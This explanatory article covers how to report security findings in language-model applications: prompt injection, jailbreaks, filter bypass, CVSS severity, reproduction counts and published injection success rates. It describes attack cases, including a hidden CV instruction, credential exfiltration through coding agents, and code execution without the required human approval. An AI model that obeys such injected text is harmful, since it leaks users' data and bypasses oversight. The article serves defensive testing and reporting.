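# Reporting security findings in language-model applications: reproduction counts, severity ratings and the OWASP Top 10

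## What is a security finding in a language-model application?

A security finding is one documented weakness in a computer system, together with the evidence that it exists. Testers, customers and outside researchers write findings, and whoever runs the system uses them to decide what to repair and how soon. The format comes from ordinary software and predates products built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Most of the format still works for LLM applications. But because of how these applications are built, a finding also has to show how often an attack works when repeated, and it often concerns a weakness that nobody can simply delete from the code.

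### The parts of the application

An LLM application is an ordinary program with a language model inside it. Often one company trains the model and another builds the product around it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines an application for recruiters that scores job applicants' CVs. With an email account added, it would have all the usual parts of an LLM application.

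In an application that screens CVs, the developers write a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before all other input, such as "Score whether this CV meets our requirements." A recruiter types a question, which is the user input. The program then fetches the relevant CVs and adds their text to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The application's email account is a tool, meaning other software that the model can trigger by writing a request in an agreed format. Finally, code processes the model's output, for example by putting it on a web page or running it as a command.

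An agent is an application that runs all this in a loop. The model's output triggers a tool, the tool's result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next step. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes agents in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and warns that hostile text entering the loop can make the agent take actions the attacker chooses.

The recruiter can type into the input box. A job applicant cannot open the tool but writes one of the documents that the model reads. NIST calls the recruiter's position query access and the applicant's position resource control, and a finding has to make clear which of them the attacker needs.

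### Why instructions and data arrive together

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers have largely solved. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into an input field, the program pastes it into its own command, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so the database cannot treat a value as a command.

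A language model has no such second channel. Before the model runs, the application joins the system prompt, the recruiter's question, the CVs and any tool results into one long text, which the model receives as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then predicts the next token. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'", and nothing in the mechanism marks one stretch of text as a command and another as material to work on. Developers can wrap the CV in tags or train the model to give the system prompt priority. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder, but they try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever close this gap the way parameterised queries closed the one in SQL.

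MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, is more hopeful. The only mitigation it rates "high" for effectiveness is to treat whatever users can control as untrusted and sanitise it by removing misleading or dangerous characters. That helps when the danger lies in special characters, but it does little against an attack written in ordinary English. MITRE itself lists "plain human language" among the attacker's means, so David C seems to be right on this point.

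### Attacks and effects

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the application developer's intent. The injection is direct if the user types the text. For example, a vulnerability record collected by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, describes how a logged-in user of an application called OpsTree REMS could get its chat assistant to reveal the hidden system prompt. The injection is indirect if the text is in content that the model reads for someone else. In David C's example, an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview.

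Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, puts it first in its current list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's definition also covers a legitimate user whose input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

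A jailbreak is a way of prompting that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, as when a user presents a forbidden request as part of a role-play and the model answers it. People often use the word as a synonym for prompt injection, and one text can be both. However, an injection defeats the application's instructions ("score this CV"), while a jailbreak defeats a restriction on what the system may produce, including restrictions that the model's maker trained into it. MITRE warns people who classify vulnerabilities that a jailbreak may have a different root cause from a badly constructed prompt.

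Filter bypass means getting input or output past a content filter, classifier or refusal, whether or not further harm follows. For example, an attacker might reword a well-known attack phrase to get past a filter that rejects any message containing it. This takes little effort, and David C warns against such blocklists because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

The remaining two terms, data exfiltration and code execution, describe what happens to the system and its owner. Data exfiltration is the transfer of data to someone who is not entitled to it. Code execution means that a system runs commands or code of the attacker's choosing. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of vulnerability records that share this weakness, has examples of both from August 2026. An attacker could plant text in a custom instructions field in Context7, a service that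 supplies programming documentation to AI coding agents. When a connected agent then made a routine documentation request, it would send credentials from the victim's machine to the attacker. In Strands Agents Tools, a package from Amazon, a crafted prompt could run code on the agent's host without the human approval the package was supposed to require.

Injection is a cause, and exfiltration and code execution are among its possible effects. MITRE calls the consequences of prompt injection "entirely contextual", ranging from a model that prints something offensive to one attached to a code interpreter, which lets the attacker run code remotely. In MITRE's worked example, a chatbot explains the difference between two kinds of software weakness. An attacker adds a request to one of the input fields, and the chatbot includes some pirate-style verse in its answer, so the injection succeeds but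 does no harm.

One weakness in Eclipse Theia, a platform for programming tools, had two possible consequences. According to a GCVE record, an attacker could plant prompt files in a code repository, and when a victim opened the repository, these files replaced the assistant's system instructions. The attacker could then steal data, because the program displayed images whose addresses could carry data out, or run commands through the program's task definitions. The injection was the same in both cases, but different parts of the application acted on the model's output.

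That part can have its own weakness, which MITRE lists separately as a product's failure to check generated output against its security, content or privacy policy. A full account of the Theia case would therefore describe how the text got in, what the model did with it, and which piece of ordinary code acted on the model's output. "Prompt injection" describes only the first step, so a reader can't tell from the term whether to expect pirate verse or a stolen password.

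An effect can also occur without an injection. For example, users can accidentally paste confidential material into an application, and it can later appear in someone else's session. A report can therefore describe an effect correctly but misidentify its cause.

### How a conventional report works

A conventional software security report gives the steps to reproduce the problem, the affected product versions, a severity, and the type of weakness. A developer follows the steps, sees the failure, finds and changes the faulty code, and then repeats the steps to confirm that the failure is gone. Three public systems keep these reports consistent across thousands of companies.

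CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE* page, it has one record per vulnerability so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue.

CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is MITRE's list of types of weakness. Each CWE number identifies a kind of mistake that occurs in many products, such as prompt injection (CWE-1427), whereas a CVE identifier refers to one flaw in one product.

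The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns ratings of a vulnerability's properties, such as whether the attacker needs an account, into a score from 0 to 10. The score comes with a short code, called the vector string, that lists those ratings.

The Amazon flaw has all of these. Its identifier is CVE-2026-78379 and its weakness type is CWE-1427. It affects versions before 0.8.5, and upgrading to that version or later fixes it. The record has two severity scores, 9.2 ("critical") under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 ("high") under CVSS 3.1, so a severity rating is incomplete without the CVSS version. The only item missing is the steps to reproduce, which a CVE record doesn't need and which usually stay in the private report to the vendor or the finder's own write-up.

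### Two assumptions that language models strain

The first is that the same steps give the same result. The CVSS standard relies on this. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, rates an attack as low in complexity when the attacker "can expect repeatable success". Ordinary software has some exceptions, such as flaws that depend on a race condition, in which two operations must happen in a certain order, and FIRST allows for attacks that need several launches before one works. With a language model, variation is normal, because the model usually picks each token partly by chance.

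MITRE advises testers to run the same test case several times, and to test again whenever the model changes. If a developer follows the reporter's steps once and the attack fails, the report may still be correct. Nor does a single success show that the attack works often. Reporters therefore give a reproduction count, such as 7 of 10, which means that one fixed attack succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

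The second assumption is that a flaw sits in a line of code that someone can patch. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes CVE as a dictionary of vulnerabilities in "specific code bases", and each record must state which ones. Some injection flaws fit this assumption. MITRE's pirate example can be fixed with one added check, because the chatbot expects two identifiers of a known pattern and the program can refuse anything else. That check wouldn't work for a CV, an email or a web page, which have no fixed format.

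In MITRE's other, harder example, an agent's system prompt contains a secret token, and a user who asks for the token gets it. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction that tells the model to refuse, which in its view reduces the risk significantly. It then suggests a better design that keeps secrets out of the prompt, since the model may reveal anything in it. Only the second repair resembles a conventional software patch, because it protects the token regardless of what the model does.

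David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable" and wants developers to focus on ordinary code that limits what the system can do. One rule he likes is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading. An assistant would then lose access to powerful tools while reading strangers' emails. The Amazon fix also changes the surrounding software. Users upgrade the package of tools, but the model stays the same and is presumably as suggestible as before.

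The cause of a finding and its fix may be in different places, and sometimes with different companies. The "affected version" also needs more care, because a model's provider can replace or update the model without the application's version number changing. A finding that names only the application may then describe a system that no longer exists.

### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad the effect is if the attack succeeds. Risk combines severity with likelihood and circumstances. NIST defines risk as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it occurs. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk," though CVSS scores are so familiar that people often read them that way.

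The base score, the part that vendors and databases publish, assumes a reasonable worst case. FIRST leaves each organisation to adjust it for its own defences and for how much the affected system matters to it. Missing information can also raise a score. If a vendor announces a vulnerability without any details, NVD rates it 10.0, the maximum.

Suppose two firms run the recruitment tool, and both copies have a weakness that lets a hidden line in a document make the tool send the contents of a mailbox to a stranger. The weakness is equally severe in both. The first firm accepts CVs from anyone on the internet. The second uses the tool only on documents written by its own staff, and its network blocks outgoing connections to unknown addresses. The second firm's risk is much lower, though the tester's report on the tool could be identical for both.

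The reproduction rate, the probability that an attack succeeds on one attempt, is only part of the likelihood, which also depends on whether and how often an attacker can try. An attack that works nine times in ten poses little danger to a firm if outsiders cannot write to its documents. If an applicant can submit a thousand CVs, an attack that works once in a hundred may be almost certain to succeed at least once.

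## How many times should an attack be repeated, and what does the count show?

Ten attempts are usually enough to show that an attack can be repeated, but they give only a rough idea of how often it works. If an injection succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts, its true reproduction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Measuring the rate to within about ten percentage points takes around a hundred attempts. Showing that an attack works less than 1% of the time takes about three hundred attempts with no successes. These figures hold only if the attempts are alike, so a tester must first define what counts as one attempt.

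### What one attempt is

An attempt is one complete run of an attack from a fresh, documented starting state, judged a success or failure by a rule the tester set beforehand.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a hidden line in a CV can make the recruitment tool email private messages to a stranger. For each attempt, the tester opens a new session, loads the same CVs and mailbox, and asks the same question. The attempt ends when the tool finishes or a time limit runs out, and it succeeds if the private text has reached the tester's own address. Even if the tool takes thirty steps and tries to send the message three times, this counts as one attempt.

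Asking the question again in the same session tests something different, because the model's input now includes the first question and its answer. State outside the chat can also affect a repeat attempt. If one attempt leaves a message in the sent folder, the tool may read it during the next.

### Why identical attempts differ

The most familiar source of variation is the random draw that usually picks each token. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token. One different token early in a reply can change everything after it, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one.

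NCC Group, a security consultancy, gives the example of an application that blocks a prompt injection. A tester used to SQL injection would conclude that the application is safe, but the injection works when the tester sends exactly the same text several more times.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding can make the answer depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a machine keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 plus 8 rounds to 1240.

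According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order of additions changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The chip adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't control. The lab got identical results when it ran the same multiplication a thousand times on one chip, which contradicts the explanation people often give, that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also attributes the changes to batching and adds that the tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable, since rounding can then decide which one ranks higher.

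Some services let users fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), on randomness in AI agents, points out that a fixed seed controls only the sampling and leaves the numerical variation in place. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) checked this by requesting thousands of replies from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds. The replies diverged, but rarely and at only a few positions in the text. The effect on one short reply is therefore probably minor, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens has many more chances to diverge.

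Changes to the model can have larger effects. If the provider updates it between Monday and Friday, attempts on those two days test different systems. The hosting company matters as well. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites evidence that identical open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) perform differently on different hosts, probably because hosts format prompts differently or compress the model to save memory.

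Agents add more variation. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists multi-step execution, changing use of tools, communication with other agents and persistent state as sources. When a test is repeated, a search tool may return a new page, or the agent may have saved a note about the earlier test in its long-term memory.

Many applications also have separate classifiers that check the model's inputs or outputs. A list of forbidden words gives the same result for the same text every time, so an attack text that it blocks will fail at every attempt. A classifier that is a language model can give different results for the same text, and its operator can retrain it without changing the main model.

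### What the tester has to record

A reproduction count needs a description of the system tested, including the model's exact version and host, the settings, the system prompt, the tools, the filters, the starting state and the dates of the attempts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a good example of recorded settings in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models, and for two of the models they list the temperature (0.8), the limits on which tokens could be chosen, the repetition penalty, the maximum input length and the seed. The temperature was the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and they kept it because a deterministic setup hides the variation that ordinary users meet. Testers of an application have the same reason to use the live product's settings, even though a temperature of zero would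 give more consistent counts.

The record must also include every attempt. If an attack works 40% of the time, about 37% of ten-attempt batches will still have at least five successes. A tester who runs three batches and reports the best one will have a count of at least 5 of 10 about 75% of the time. This matters for rules with a cut-off, such as the 50% threshold in OpenAI's bounty terms. Stopping as soon as the count looks good causes a similar distortion, so the tester should choose the number of attempts in advance.

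Detailed logs also let someone else check the count later. For *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) wanted to re-examine published jailbreak results, but the available logs weren't detailed enough, so they had to run the experiments themselves. NIST's notice about a draft guide to testing language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge."

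### Deciding what counts as a success

Some successful attacks leave evidence that anyone can check, such as a message at the test address or a new file on the server. With a jailbreak, somebody has to read the reply and decide whether it contains what the safeguards should have prevented. Researchers with thousands of replies usually leave this to a program called a judge.

The choice of judge can greatly change the result. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword judge, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes in 150 cases. A language model that also checked whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 4. The researchers looked at 50 of the replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. They caution that a disagreement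 between judges doesn't by itself show which one is wrong, but the keyword judge was clearly wrong about those 31.

A language model acting as judge can also contradict itself. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked judges for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". The measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so the judge caused it, not the attacks. A zero temperature makes a judge more consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Ten verdicts on one reply are also a poor substitute for ten attempts, because they measure only the judge's consistency.

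Judges may make different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on one system and to miss real successes on the other. Similarly, if a repaired model words its replies differently, the judge may make more or fewer mistakes, and the count will change even if the attack works as often as before.

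False alarms also accumulate over many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successes, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless replies is about 87%. Somebody should read the reply marked as a success before reporting a count such as 1 of 100 as a finding.

### One prompt or many variants

A reproduction count measures how often one fixed attack succeeds when it is repeated. Research papers more often give an attack success rate, the share of successes over a set of different attacks or requests. Monteuuis and colleagues describe how much the two can differ. A published method may have a success rate of 80% against a recent commercial model, but a prompt it generates for another model may work on that model in only 5 of 10 attempts.

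A developer who wants to reproduce a finding needs the exact prompt and its reproduction count. The developer also needs to know whether similar prompts work, because an attacker can try those too. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting prompts to get past another, with three different instruction templates. On Mistral-7B, the best template succeeded on 69% of the harmful requests, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%.

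A success rate from a set of variants also describes only the variants tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a test from its performance on the wider set of similar questions, and calculates the two differently. If a tester tries twenty rewordings of an attack and six work, the success rate for those twenty is 30%. An estimate for all possible rewordings would be less certain and would depend on how the tester chose the twenty.

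Testers often try many variants of an attack and report the one that works best, which makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If twenty variants each work 40% of the time, a given variant has only about a 5.5% chance of succeeding in at least 7 of 10 attempts, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 68%. Testers can avoid this by running the best variant again ten or more times and reporting only the new attempts as its reproduction count.

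### How much a count can vary by luck

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed count. The procedure for a 95% interval should capture the true rate in about 95% of cases.

The formula in most textbooks adds and subtracts a margin based on the observed share. It works badly with few attempts. After 0 of 10 successes, the margin is zero, which implies that the attack can never work. After 9 of 10, the upper limit is 109%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook interval contains the true rate. With ten attempts and a true rate of 50%, it does so 89% of the time instead of 95%. More attempts don't reliably help, since the figure is 95% for 17 attempts but only 92% for 40. For 40 attempts or fewer, they recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval, which give very similar results.

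The Wilson interval is easier to calculate. It takes each possible true rate in turn and keeps those under which the observed count would be unsurprising. For an observed share s in n attempts, with z equal to 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 7 of 10, s is 0.7 and n is 10. The middle of the interval is (0.7 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384, or about 0.644. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.384, or about 0.248. The interval runs from about 40% to 89%. For 5 of 10, the same calculation gives 24% to 76%, so a tester cannot tell whether the attack works on most attempts or only a quarter of them.

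Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many attempts. For an observed share of 70%, the interval is 48% to 85% with 20 attempts, 56% to 81% with 50, and 60% to 78% with 100.

This calculation accounts only for chance. It doesn't correct for a bad judge, a model that changed during testing or a tester who left out failed attempts, and it applies only to the system and settings tested.

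### When the attack never works

A result of 0 successes in 10 attempts doesn't show that an attack is impossible. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works a quarter of the time therefore has about a 6% chance of failing 10 times in a row.

When an attack fails in all n attempts, the "rule of three" estimates how high its true success rate might still be. The upper limit is the rate at which n straight failures would have only a 5% chance, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is about 30% for 0 successes in 10 attempts, 5% for 0 in 60, and 1% for 0 in 300.

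The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might assume it never happens. They stated it for more than 30 patients, but it is also a reasonable guide for ten attempts, where the exact limit is 26%.

Other methods give slightly different limits. A statistics note from the University of York uses a 2.5% chance instead of 5%, because it treats zero as one end of a two-sided interval, which puts the limit for 0 of 10 at 31%. The Wilson interval ends at 28%. These differences would not change a decision about a finding, since under all these methods ten failures do not rule out an attack that works one time in four.

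### The chance of at least one success

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. Since the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For an attack that works 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 attempts.

Ignoring the number of attempts can make one attack method look much better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. The first method generated 392 replies to each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the rival generated a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

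If an attack needs to be dependable, it also matters how often every attempt succeeds. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on ordinary banking tasks rather than attacks, reports both this rate and the rate of at least one success. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks (76%) at least once in eight attempts, but it didn't complete any task all eight times.

The formula needs a value for p, which a small test can't estimate precisely. If 1 of 20 attempts succeeds, the estimate is 5%, which gives a 64% chance of at least one success in the next 20 attempts. But the Wilson interval for 1 of 20 runs from about 0.9% to 24%, so that chance could be anything from 16% to more than 99%.

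### When repetition gains the attacker less than the formula predicts

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect another. A common mistake is to use an average over many different attacks.

Suppose a tester has 100 attack prompts. Fifty of them work 10% of the time and fifty never work, so the average rate is 5%. If each prompt gets 20 attempts, the formula predicts that 64% will succeed at least once, but the real figure is 44%. With 60 attempts each, the formula predicts 95%, but the real figure is about 50%, the highest it can go.

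Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this with real models in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, which studied repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful prompts. Each prompt on its own followed the formula, but the average over all the prompts generally rose much more slowly, because a small group had extremely low success rates and needed a great many attempts.

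Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this observation to make predictions. They estimate how the rates vary across requests, using a flexible curve called a Beta distribution, instead of relying on one average rate. One of the curve's parameters, α, determines how quickly the attack succeeds on the remaining requests. If every attempt has failed on a share F of the requests after n attempts, the share on which every attempt has failed after N attempts is roughly F × (n/N)^α.

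For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the method predicts that about 84% will succeed within 1,000. If all the requests had the same success rate, the figure would be above 99.9%. When the researchers used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They warn that α applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced it.

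Even repeating one fixed attack can break the formula's assumptions. An application might store a refusal and return it every time, or close the attacker's account after three suspicious messages. The attack may also depend on a hidden condition. If a CV injection works only when the recruiter's mailbox contains a certain kind of message, it may succeed at half of all companies and fail every time at the others.

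The formula's estimate can also be too low. Nguyen and colleagues note that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each failure and changes the prompt. It is most reliable when the same prompt is repeated with a fresh start each time, which is also what a reproduction count measures.

### Checking whether a fix worked

Suppose an attack succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts. The developer changes the application, and the attack then succeeds in 0 of 10. This is only weak evidence that the fix worked.

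An attack might succeed in three of ten attempts before a fix and in none of ten after it. If the fix made no difference, the three successes were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20 attempts. By Fisher's exact test, the chance that all three fell in the first ten is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or about 0.105. A useless fix would therefore produce a result this favourable about one time in ten, whereas researchers usually want a probability below 0.05.

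Three successes in ten attempts don't establish that an attack has a 30% success rate. The Wilson interval goes down to 11%, and at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 31% of the time, compared with only 3% at a 30% rate.

If the attack keeps failing after the fix, more attempts give stronger evidence that the fix worked. When the attack succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts before the fix and 0 of 16 after, the test gives a p-value of about 0.046. With 0 of 20 after, the p-value is about 0.030. If the tester also doubles the attempts before the fix, and the results are 6 of 20 before and 0 of 20 after, it falls to about 0.010.

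The test can show only that the two sets of attempts differed, not why. If the tester ran them two weeks apart, the model's provider may have updated the model in between. Alternating between the old and new versions of the application on the same day largely avoids this problem. A clean count also applies only to the prompt the tester repeated. A filter that blocks the exact wording of the attack could produce 0 successes in 300 attempts and still let a reworded version through.

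Some fixes need less statistical evidence. If a developer removes the recruitment tool's ability to send email, a reviewer can confirm from the code that the model cannot send it, whatever it writes. Repeated attempts matter most when the fix is a new instruction, a retrained model or a classifier, because a reviewer cannot tell from the code whether the fix works.

The intervals in this table are Wilson 95% intervals, and all of them assume fresh attempts on one fixed attack.

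| Successes | Plausible true rate | What the count supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% | The attack probably doesn't work most of the time. It may still work one time in four. |
| 0 of 60 | 0–6% | The attack is rare at most, for this prompt and version. |
| 0 of 300 | 0–1.3% | The attack is very rare at most, for this prompt and version. |
| 1 of 10 | 2–40% | The attack is possible, if someone has checked the one success. Its frequency is almost unknown. |
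| 3 of 10 | 11–60% | The attack is repeatable. It may work on a minority or a majority of attempts. |
| 5 of 10 | 24–76% | The attack is repeatable. The count cannot show whether the rate is above or below 50%. |
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% | The attack works often. A rate slightly below 50% is still possible. |
| 10 of 10 | 72–100% | The attack works on most attempts. The count doesn't show that it always works. |
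| 70 of 100 | 60–78% | The attack works on more than half of attempts. |
| 3 of 10 before a fix, 0 of 10 after | 11–60%, then 0–28% | Weak evidence that the rate fell (Fisher test, about 0.105). |
| 6 of 20 before a fix, 0 of 20 after | 15–52%, then 0–16% | Good evidence that the rate fell for this prompt (about 0.010). |

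## What have experiments with repeated attempts found?

In tests of commercial models, repeated attacks succeeded less often than the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ predicts, where p is the average success rate of a single attempt and k is the number of attempts. The best-defended models have become much harder to attack since 2025. The published rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers used and how they defined success.

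### The US agent-hijacking tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early experiment of this kind in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings for office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent works on an ordinary request and comes across text containing instructions to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

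CAISI ran the repetition experiment on five such tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt each and 80% with 25. CAISI doesn't explain how it calculated the second figure, but it is presumably the share of cases in which at least one of the 25 attempts worked, because repetition would not raise the average rate of single attempts.

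If the attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt in every case, it would have succeeded at least once in practically all of them. Even an attack that works one time in ten has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. The 20% of cases in which the attack never succeeded must therefore be mostly ones where it hardly ever works. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern with jailbreaks.

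CAISI got a larger increase by changing the attack. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, its staff wrote new attacks for this particular model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested the attacks on other office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The two experiments used different tasks, so their increases aren't strictly comparable, but a tester with limited time would probably learn more from designing a better attack than from repeating a weak one.

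### Prompt-injection rates for the models of 2026

The newest figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan, a security company, launched in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's Claude models did slightly worse. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result, at 94.3%. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, although it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

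UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the tracker's 15 attacks as different attacks, not repeats of one, so the 2.3% is the chance that at least one of them gets through.

Developers publish similar figures in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany new models. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

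Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives prompt-injection success rates for Opus 5, which dates from July, of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. The rates for the older Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%, only slightly below the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

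Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent, and no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, and that limit applies only if the scenarios resemble what real attackers would try.

Results for longer series of attempts are available for earlier models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that model, from late 2025, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports results for up to 200 attempts from the February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, no attempt succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface,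 the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt. By the 200th attempt it was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on.

The last column of this table gives the rate that the formula predicts if every case had the same chance of success.

| Target and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
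| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five CAISI tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | over 99.9% |

The formula is roughly right for ten or fifteen attempts at a low rate and badly wrong for a hundred or more.

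Improvement from one model generation to the next is harder to measure because the test also changed. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate near zero for that model on the earlier benchmark, at both one and a hundred attempts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, a new benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks replaced the earlier one because a test that almost every attack fails can no longer separate good models from better ones. Opus 4.5's 63% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different attacks and different numbers of attempts. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence of progress because both models took the same test.

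### Measuring the attacker's cost

A success rate doesn't measure the effort of finding a working attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates that effort in dollars. The group broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software that recombines them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyber attacks. It then estimated what an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one.

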